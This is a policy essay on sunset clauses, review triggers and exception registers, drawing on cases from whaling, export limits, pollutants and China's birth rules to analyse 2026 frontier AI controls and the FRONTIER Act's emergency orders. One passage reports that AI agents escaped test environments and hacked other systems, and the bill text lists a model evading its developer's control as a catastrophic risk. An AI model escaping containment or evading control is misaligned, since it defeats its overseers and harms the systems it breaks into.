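Supporters of the moratorium have good reason to call this a success. Whales reproduce slowly, so a mistaken return to hunting could take decades to undo, and supporters wanted a rule that only broad agreement could end. Critics can say that the scientific condition was largely met and that opponents of whaling then relied on a second condition they did not want met. Many member governments object to whaling however many whales there are, so no assessment of whale numbers could have settled the disagreement. The stalemate also led Japan to leave the IWC in 2019 and resume commercial whaling in its own waters, outside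 the IWC's control.

### Export limits on fast computers

A trigger can also apply to a number in a rule, without ending the rule. In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export fast computers to many countries, with speed measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In October 1995 the Clinton administration set the limits for about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones.

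Computers improved so fast that ordinary office machines were soon close to these limits. The administration raised them to 6,500 and 12,300 in July 1999, and by January 2001 there was a single limit of 85,000, twelve times the civilian figure of 1995. Without the increases, exporters would have needed licences to sell machines that foreign armies could buy in ordinary shops.

Congress had tried to slow this down. In 1997 it required exporters to notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to the same countries. To raise that threshold, the president had to send Congress a report on the military uses of the faster machines and whether they were available elsewhere, then wait 180 days. If computer speeds double every eighteen months, they rise by about 26 per cent in 180 days, so a new threshold was already out of date when it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

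No stated condition forced any of these increases. Computer makers had a strong interest in higher limits, and their lobbying served as the trigger. Nobody had a comparable interest in checking what the faster machines would do for a foreign military. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticised the government for making the 1995 decision without properly assessing the threat. An informal system like this tends to loosen a control faster than it tightens it.

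### How a compute threshold drifts

Several AI laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's and New York's laws on frontier models both set the threshold at 10²⁶. New York's also requires a computing cost above $100 million and covers models trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*).

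Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do because a developer can count it before the model exists. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

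President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If compute requirements halve every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer needs only 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/*h*) operations to match what 10²⁶ achieved at the start. In December 2026, *t* is 38.

| Halving time | Fall in compute needed | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 194 times | 5 × 10²³ |
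| 8 months | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months | 6.6 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

On the middle estimate, a developer could now match a model that was just over the 2023 line while staying below even the European threshold. This calculation is rough, because it extends a trend measured up to 2023 and uses how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to their ability to help with a cyberattack. It also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as training a small model on a stronger model's answers or letting a model compute for longer before it replies. Both would make the drift faster.

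In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, submitted to a California working group on frontier AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) accept that any fixed threshold will go out of date. They still defend thresholds as a first filter because, at any given time, models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and developers find training compute hard to disguise. Arnold and Bernardo also point out that experience may show that models just above the threshold present few risks, in which case the law burdens their developers needlessly.

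Whether a regulator should raise or lower a threshold that has drifted therefore depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and it will reach more developers, including smaller ones, each year. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise, as the limits on computer exports did. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause that states which models the law is for. Without one, developers can argue for a higher threshold by saying the law is about the frontier, and safety groups can argue for a lower one by saying it is about danger.

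The drafters of Biden's order meant its 10²⁶ figure to be temporary and open to revision. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but by the end of that year legislators in California and New York had written the same figure into their laws. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still fits current technology, research and international standards. But it sets no level at which the number must change, and the legislature doesn't have to act on the assessment.

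The European law is more flexible. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities are high enough, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. This corrects errors one model at a time, but it also gives officials more discretion. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, think bright-line rules are necessary but doubt that compute is the right line. They warn that some developers may stop training just below the threshold and release models with errors that further training would have removed.

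The law could set a numerical trigger for revising the threshold by naming a set of capability tests and recording how models at the threshold score when the law takes effect. Once a model trained with a tenth of the compute matched those scores, the regulator would have to reset the threshold within a fixed time. On the middle estimate, this would happen about every 27 months. Someone other than the developers would have to run the tests, because a developer who preferred the old threshold could hold back a model's performance, much as Chinese local officials had reason to leave births out of their reports.

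### Scientific consensus and public support as conditions

Some proposed controls would end on conditions that no test score could measure. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced AI, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

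These conditions are more specific than the Open Letter, since they identify two things to look for. But they don't define how broad a consensus must be or who should judge it, and they set no date for checking whether they have been met. They also don't force a decision. The prohibition may not end until both conditions are met, but even then nobody has to end it or vote on it, so a government could acknowledge a consensus and leave the ban in place for another thirty years.

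Supporters can fairly reply that a short public statement isn't a draft law, and that the lopsided design is deliberate. If superintelligence could escape human control, lifting the ban too early might be impossible to correct, while lifting it too late would only delay the benefits. Judgement may also suit the question better than a numerical threshold. Suppose a large majority of researchers, 80 out of 100, think a system is safe, but the other 20 expect it to cause a catastrophe. Few people would board an aircraft if a fifth of the experts expected it to crash. A reviewer would need to know why the 20 disagree and whether anyone has answered them.

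A trigger that relies on judgement gives power to whoever chooses the judges. In 2004, for example, China's birth-planning commission made Song Jian a leader of its policy research. An AI ministry that depended on a ban could choose its panel in the same way, and so could a government eager to please AI companies. The whaling moratorium shows a second risk. Scientists largely met their condition, but a political condition kept the moratorium in place.

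The missing parts could be added without reducing the question to a number. Several institutions with no stake in the ban could each appoint some members of a standing panel, which would answer the same published question every two years and publish its dissents. A vote in the legislature would be a clearer test of public support than an opinion poll, whose result can depend on the wording. If the panel said yes, the legislature would have to vote within a set number of months. The ban would remain in force if the panel said no or failed to report, or if the legislature voted to keep it.

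## Exception registers: counting who is let off

The share of people who need an exception from a rule can trigger a review of that rule, but somebody has to count them. A public exception register that lists each exception's holder, reason, scope and end date makes this count possible.

Each entry in an exception register should name the holder, so that rivals and neighbours can see who has been let off. It should state the reason, so that reviewers can compare it with what has changed since. The scope should include a quantity where there is one, so that reviewers can see whether use is shrinking. An end date makes the holder reapply. The register should also give the total number of people or companies the rule covers, because without it reviewers can't tell whether 500 exceptions are a small fraction of those covered or nearly all of them.

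A register can stop exceptions from becoming permanent by giving each one an end date. It can also show when a rule no longer fits the people it covers, because anyone can count the entries. The designers of three environmental systems cared mostly about end dates, and the systems' results differ considerably.

### Pollutants: five years unless extended

The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, commits countries to end or restrict the use of persistent organic pollutants. These are toxic chemicals that last for years, travel around the world and build up in fatty tissue. A country can register for a "specific exemption" to keep making or using a listed chemical for a stated purpose. Article 4, reprinted in the convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, requires a public register of the types of exemption, the countries that hold them and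 their expiry dates. An exemption ends five years after the ban on that chemical takes effect, unless the country chose an earlier date or the member governments extend it by up to five years. Once no country holds a particular type of exemption, no country can register for it again.

The exemptions for HBCD, a flame retardant in building insulation, have all ended. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions*, the European Union gave up its exemption, which covered an estimated 13,000 tonnes a year, in August 2017. Those of Brazil, Czechia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye ended in November 2019. The ban had taken effect later in South Korea and China, so their exemptions ended in October 2020 and December 2021. The convention's members then closed the category.

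The register also has columns for quantity and reason, which Article 4 doesn't require, and governments have often put little in them. China listed its use of HBCD as "Not known", and Iran wrote that its data on another flame retardant were "not yet established". Both got their exemptions anyway, so the register is a poor guide to how much exemptions matter, though it is a good record of when they end.

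A government that wants to extend an exemption must send a written justification at least twelve months before the last conference of member governments before the exemption expires. Other governments can comment, and the treaty's secretariat reports on the alternatives. If the conference does nothing, the exemption ends. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*, South Korea is the only country that has used this process. It applied in May 2024 to keep using firefighting foam that contains PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals. A year later the conference extended the exemption to 2 June 2030.

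A single extension request in two decades suggests that the five-year limit works, but governments can also get long exemptions by writing them into the ban itself. In 2023 they agreed to ban UV-328, which protects plastics and paints from sunlight. The Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions* shows that some replacement parts containing it may stay in use until 2044. In 2025 the convention's conference reopened the ban and added an aircraft exemption proposed by Ethiopia. The European Union's negotiating position, published by EU Monitor, was to support the exemption only if it lasted no more than five years. Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, called the reopening "unprecedented" in Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions*.

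The same article cites an analysis by IPEN, a network of campaign groups. It found that governments banned 18 chemicals or classes of chemicals between 2001 and 2011 but only eight between 2012 and 2022, and granted more exemptions in the later period. This may be because many of the early bans covered old pesticides that few countries still wanted, while the later ones covered chemicals used in cars, aircraft and medical equipment.

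The register also leaves out some users. Article 4 excludes uses that are open to every member. India and nearly twenty other countries are bound by a new ban only if they separately accept it, so until they do, they can keep using the chemical without an exemption and without appearing in the register.

### Methyl bromide: from 16,050 tonnes to 2.85

Growers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, and developing countries by 2015. Governments could ask for exemptions for "critical uses", one year at a time.

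At first the exemptions looked likely to defeat the ban. For 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries, the treaty's members approved 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide, including 9,553 for the United States. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network North America (PANNA) complained in *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole* that the promised end of use hadn't happened. The later figures come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

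| Year of use | Tonnes requested by developed countries | Tonnes approved | Approved for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

Those who wanted an exemption had to make the case for it. American users had to apply every September, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*. Their government then had to convince an expert committee that there was no workable alternative and that existing stocks couldn't meet the need. The committee could recommend less than a government had asked for, and the treaty's members made the final decision. For 2005 and 2008 they approved about 85 per cent of the tonnage requested. The committee used the latest approved amount as its baseline for the next request, so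 the cuts accumulated. From 2006 to 2017 the United States asked each year for less than it had been allowed the year before.

The procedure would have achieved much less if growers had had no alternatives. Other fumigants and non-chemical methods became available, and the treaty's fund paid for projects in developing countries, which had replaced 91.5 per cent of their restricted uses by the 2015 deadline. Growers also changed more slowly than the falling requests suggest, because they could ask for less while using up existing stocks. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the country's exemption for 2005. TEAP warns against treating lower requests as proof that growers had adopted alternatives.

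The last exemption was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and noted Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026. So the exemptions did end, but twenty years after developed countries were supposed to stop.

The yearly figures cover only the uses that the treaty restricts. Fumigating traded goods to stop pests from crossing borders is permanently exempt and needs no yearly approval. TEAP also thinks countries might hold about 1,000 tonnes in stocks they don't have to report, or about 350 times Canada's last exemption.

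### Lead solder: when delay extends the exemption

European Union law restricts ten hazardous substances in electrical equipment, including lead and mercury. The European Commission can exempt a particular use for a limited time, for example because no reliable substitute exists. A company that wants a renewal must apply at least 18 months before the exemption expires. Under *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the Commission should normally decide at least six months before the expiry date. But the exemption stays valid until the Commission decides, and if the Commission refuses the renewal, the exemption lasts another 12 to 18 months.

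The European Commission's *Review of the Directive* (2023) found that decisions took more than 24 months on average, and that more than 60 requests were waiting in December 2022. If a holder applies for renewal at the last permitted moment, the exemption will therefore typically last at least six months past its expiry date, and at least eighteen if the Commission refuses to renew it. Even a company with a weak case therefore has a good reason to apply. The Commission also found that poorly documented applications take longer to assess, so a careless application may keep an exemption in force longer than a careful one.

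The exemption for lead in high-temperature solder, which joins parts inside electronic components, has had the same wording since 2003. For most equipment it was due to expire on 21 July 2021. Companies asked for renewal in mid-January 2020, about a week before the deadline. The Commission's consultants finished their assessment in February 2022, and the Commission decided on 8 September 2025, more than four years after the expiry date. Even a refusal would have left the exemption in force until at least September 2026.

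The European Commission's *Exemption for lead in high melting temperature solders* (2025) describes an exemption that covers thousands of tonnes of lead a year and that companies used "sometimes without any technical need for it". Experts from the member states complained that applicants had supplied too little evidence. The Commission renewed the exemption for a short period, added seven narrower ones for particular kinds of use, and warned that missing data could lead to a refusal next time.

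There were good reasons for some of the delay. Lead-free solder wasn't ready for every use, so even a prompt decision would probably have renewed most of the exemption. Each change also needs separate legislation, and the Commission adopted about 80 such acts between 2012 and 2022. The rule that keeps exemptions in force also protects manufacturers, who could otherwise lose the right to sell a product because officials were slow.

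Different defaults explain a good part of the difference between the lead solder and methyl bromide exemptions. If nobody acted, a methyl bromide exemption ended with the year, while an EU exemption for lead solder continues. Growers therefore had a strong reason to send complete evidence on time, because a slow decision hurt them. Companies that use lead solder are not harmed by a slow decision. The exemptions also differed in scope. The treaty's members approved a number of tonnes for a named country and crop, and could cut that amount every year. An EU exemption covers any company that uses lead in the permitted way, in any amount, so the Commission can narrow it only by rewriting it.

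A legislature could protect applicants without giving them unlimited extra time. For example, an exemption could continue for up to six months after its end date if the holder had filed a complete renewal application on time. After that it would end unless the regulator had renewed it. The regulator would then have to explain a late decision to angry companies, which would give it more reason to decide on time than it has now.

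### What a count would have shown in China

China's exceptions had conditions but usually no end dates, and nobody published a national total of the people they covered while they were spreading. The provinces published their birth rules in local newspapers and later on websites. Gu and colleagues compiled the first national total in 2007, 23 years after the central leadership had told provinces to write their own regulations. The commission's estimate of policy fertility for 1990 was an average, which doesn't show how many people were under each rule.

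If the Open Letter had required a review of the one-child limit once half of those it covered came under an exception, whether the review was due by the late 1990s would have depended on what the reviewers counted.

| What the reviewers count | Share let off the strict rule | Review at 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces with a looser general rule for rural couples | 24 of 30, or 80% | Yes |
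| People living under a looser rule | 64.6% | Yes |
| Couples allowed a second child | 37% | No |

The count of provinces excludes Tibet. The figure for people covers everyone outside the 35.4 per cent under the strict rule. The figure for couples is lower because the 63 per cent limited to one child include couples under the 1.5-child rule whose first child was a son.

Moving the threshold would have made little difference. Any level between 37 and 64.6 per cent would have triggered a review if the register counted people, but not if it counted couples. A legislature debating whether to set the line at 45 or 55 per cent would have done better to debate which of the two to count.

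Even if the count of couples shows that the limit still restricted most of them, a rule can do that after it has lost its purpose. Fertility in the late 1990s was already around 1.5 children per woman, and the number of couples held to one child couldn't show whether they would have had more. The count of people shows that the general rule no longer described how the government treated most of the population, which is a good reason to make leaders reconsider it. Reviewers would still need the count of couples to judge how heavy the burden was, so a register should publish both. The law should specify in advance which count triggers the review, or officials will choose after seeing the results, as Kingston's council did with its vacancy rate.

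A count of exceptions can miss a rule that no longer fits. Jiangsu held almost everyone to one child, so a count there would have been close to zero. The limit probably suited Jiangsu no better than its neighbours, but its government was less willing to make concessions. A trigger based on exceptions therefore works best alongside one based on the problem the rule addresses, such as the fertility rate.

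### Objections to registers

Governments sometimes keep exceptions secret, as China's leaders at first did with the one for rural couples with a daughter. Gu and colleagues suggest that the government later did little to explain its concessions because it didn't want to seem to give in to foreign criticism. That is a poor reason to keep citizens from learning about a permission they could use. Protecting military or commercial secrets is a better reason, and an entry for an AI developer might reveal a model it hadn't announced. Leaving the entry out would make the total useless, but a regulator could show the full entry to an independent auditor and publish only its type, its end date and its effect on the total.

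Officials could also manipulate the count. If a trigger had existed in 1988, when the 1.5-child rule became national policy, the birth-planning commission could have called that rule the rural standard instead of an exception. Only the 11 per cent of people under the two-child and three-child rules would then have counted as let off, and no review would have followed. To prevent this, the law would have to measure exceptions against the original rule, whatever officials later called them. A trigger could also lead officials to refuse deserving cases to keep the total under half, or to let couples off informally, as village leaders often did. It might have left villagers worse off if it had made the commission less willing to permit second births.

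Registers take a lot of work to run. In March 2024 the methyl bromide committee met for four days in Ho Chi Minh City and had only one request to assess, for the 2.85 tonnes in Canada. The EU's backlog comes partly from narrowing its exemptions, which makes each one easier to judge but leads to more applications. The lead solder exemption is now split into eight entries, and each will need a decision when it expires. A regulator could reduce the work by giving small exceptions longer terms, but it would have to track their total, because many small exceptions can add up to a large one.

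The best-connected applicants may still win exemptions. The United States received about 60 per cent of the methyl bromide approved for 2005. In China, rural families who resisted won concessions, while city residents got almost nothing. A public list of names and reasons helps only if someone is ready to challenge them. The European Commission reports that competing companies and campaign groups are taking less part in its assessments, so it relies more on what applicants say. Many exemptions now matter to only a few companies, so outsiders have little reason to spend time on them.

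The methyl bromide system partly addressed this problem. Members of its expert committee had to declare their interests, and could recommend a smaller amount when a government failed to show that it needed all it had asked for. They also compared each request with what growers elsewhere had achieved without the gas.

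## Controls on frontier AI in 2026 and their time limits

With any control on frontier AI, it matters when the control ends, who can renew it and who gets an exception. Outsiders can find out very little of this about the main American control, whereas anyone can look up the rules for exempting a pollutant or a kind of solder. In June 2026 the American government forced a company to take two AI models off the market for nineteen days, and in November it was still refusing to release information on how it examines new models.

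### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare called the result "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

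No American statute sets up a licensing regime for AI models, but the leading developers seem to face something like one. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best products will probably hand over a new model when officials ask, and wait until they have finished, even if it is legally free to refuse. It does so without the protections a written licensing law would normally include, which are criteria for approval, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The comparison has limits, because a company could challenge the export controls in court and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks.

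The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the testing framework's terms were still unavailable in early November. Officials have a case for keeping some of them secret, because a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But publishing the length of a review or the way to contest its result wouldn't reveal the tests.

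An executive order lasts until a president revokes it, unless it sets its own end date, and the export control law of 2018 has no expiry date. Neither sets a date by which the Commerce Department must return a withdrawn model or explain why it hasn't.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow the development of their models. Four subscribers to AI services then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Companies can end voluntary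 controls whenever they like, and a court might order an end to the slowdown.

In October Trump launched a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The deadline applies only to the assessment, and nobody has to act on the findings.

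### Exceptions for chip buyers

Export controls also limit the supply of chips for training frontier models, but the government has granted exceptions. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department approved about two dozen companies as buyers or server assemblers, and a *New York Times* investigation found that some had ties to blacklisted companies or suppliers of China's military.

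On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that showed the scale of the exceptions. By 11 May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent had approval to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

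These records give the holder and the quantity, two of the things an exception register needs, but they became public six months late and only because a committee chair chose to release them. With a public register, members of Congress could have objected to particular buyers in the spring, before any chips had shipped. The department issued an interim rule on advanced chips on 16 November. Despite the name, an interim rule usually stays in force until the agency replaces it.

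### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union has published its rules in full. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum exceeds €15 million only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

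The AI Act, which grants these powers, has no end date. The text adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, but legislators don't have to act on the result. The Commission's power to change certain details by itself, including the compute threshold, lasts five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before the end. Unlike under a normal sunset clause, the power's opponents have to act to end it.

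So far the EU has mostly changed the AI Act's start dates. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems are a separate category from frontier models.

Only some of the Act's exceptions have end dates. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act permanently excludes military and national security uses, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Companies do not have to apply for the research exemption, so there is no list of those relying on it.

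The research exemption became important when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks through software tools, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

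The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does deliberately to gather data, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly. The Commission's case would be simpler for any model already on sale when the test took place, because the exemption covers only the period before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has no power over frontier models at the stage when these incidents happened, and only new legislation could change that.

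### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

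Neither California's law nor New York's has an expiry date. California's comes closest to a review clause, since it requires a state department to assess the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. The main exceptions are for smaller companies, which have lighter duties or none until they grow.

These laws have no end date, but that matters less than it would for a licence because they rely on disclosure and fines. A law that outlived its purpose would leave developers with unnecessary paperwork but wouldn't keep a model from the public. The more immediate threat to these laws comes from several bills in Congress that would override them.

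### A three-year override, then a permanent one

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on jobs, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but only for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Its provisions for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would reportedly also have ended after three years.

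Under a temporary override, the companies that want a single national rule would have to persuade Congress to renew the override, or the states could enforce their own laws again. The companies would therefore have a reason to accept stronger federal rules in exchange for a renewal, and states would have a reason to keep their laws ready. The drawback is that developers would have to plan for the possible return of several different sets of rules. Supporters of the state laws might also object to losing them for even three years. According to Roll Call, a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

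On 23 July Obernolte and five cosponsors, including Trahan, introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The new bill omits the three-year limit, and none of its nine sections puts an end date on the override.

The new override may be narrower, which could explain why the sponsors were willing to make it permanent. It covers transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, set rules for companies that use AI and decide which systems their own agencies buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the sponsors are targeting. The bill's wording is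 less clear. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. Two other Californian laws of September 2026, on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, might also survive if they put no duties on developers.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer's duties would depend on its revenue and its AI spending over the previous 36 months.

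| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside body at least every six months |

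Under the bill, a large developer must file a disclosure statement each year and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model, but officials have no stated power to reject a properly completed statement. Officials license the outside bodies that assess the very large companies, but they don't license developers.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

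The bill gives officials no power to lower its thresholds. Officials are supposed to set the compute threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in training efficiency. But those gains are a reason to lower the threshold, because if the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall to an eighth between one review and the next. An official who found that models below the threshold had become dangerous could only report this and wait for Congress. The sponsors may have wanted to stop a future official from extending the rules to small companies, but the revenue and spending tests already protect those companies from the heavier duties.

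Other exceptions have no time limit either. Lawful federal government activity does not count as a catastrophic risk. A developer that supplies a model under security restrictions may delay its public report until it first deploys the model without them, provided the Under Secretary gets the report at the start. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must justify each redaction and give the Under Secretary the full version. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered large developers, showing how many have these duties, but the bill does not require a central list of the exceptions.

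### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, on emergency orders, has the most detailed time limits in any of the bills. The June draft's table of contents lists no similar section. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

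A licensed assessor that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too imminent.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
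| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses at the latest |
| 135 | A final order lapses at the latest, if the Secretary issued it just before day 45 |
| 225 | A first renewal of the full 90 days lapses |

A developer could shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing early. The Secretary has 30 days to decide after receiving the request, and the order lapses seven days after the decision. If the developer asked on day 1, the provisional order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order replaced it. A request made after day 8 would not change the latest possible end date, because the 45-day limit comes first.

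Government delay would favour the developer. If a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order until the hearing produces a decision. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the provisional order would lapse on day 45, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. By contrast, the EU's exemption for lead solder continues until officials decide.

The Secretary must give full reasons for the final order in a written finding that states its factual basis. The order lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Congress gets a copy of each order and renewal within three days but has no vote.

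Every emergency order must also state the criteria for ending it. The Secretary must rescind the order once those criteria are met, or once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. This is a real review trigger, but it is weakened because the Secretary both writes the criteria and judges whether the developer has met them. The bill doesn't require a measurable test, and it doesn't stop the Secretary from writing different criteria into a renewal.

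Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A nineteen-day suspension, like the one Anthropic faced in June, could therefore begin and end without judicial review. A federal court in Washington could review a final order, but could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

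### Renewal without a limit

The bill doesn't cap the number of renewals, so a Secretary could keep one model suspended for 35 years, the life of the one-child limit, with about 142 consecutive 90-day orders. The Secretary would have to decide on each order and give written reasons that a developer could challenge in court, whereas China's leaders never had to make a formal decision to keep their limit.

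That is a much stronger protection, but it depends on one official reconsidering the question honestly. American export controls stayed in force under an emergency that presidents renewed every year from 2001 until Congress replaced it. The requirement for fresh facts makes routine renewal harder here. A cap would have its own danger, because it could force the government to release a model that could still cause mass deaths.

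An order that lasted 35 years would probably do so through the model's successors, because no company is likely to want to sell the same model for that long. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A company that used its suspended model to train the next one would extend the restriction to the new model, though each renewal would still need a new finding.

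Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government couldn't let an order lapse and then reimpose it on the same ground through an emergency declaration. But the rule depends on the government's stated reason. Export controls would probably remain available if the Commerce Department withdrew a model to keep foreigners from using it and didn't cite the risk of catastrophe. The rule also covers only frontier models, so it wouldn't protect the developer of a model below the compute threshold.

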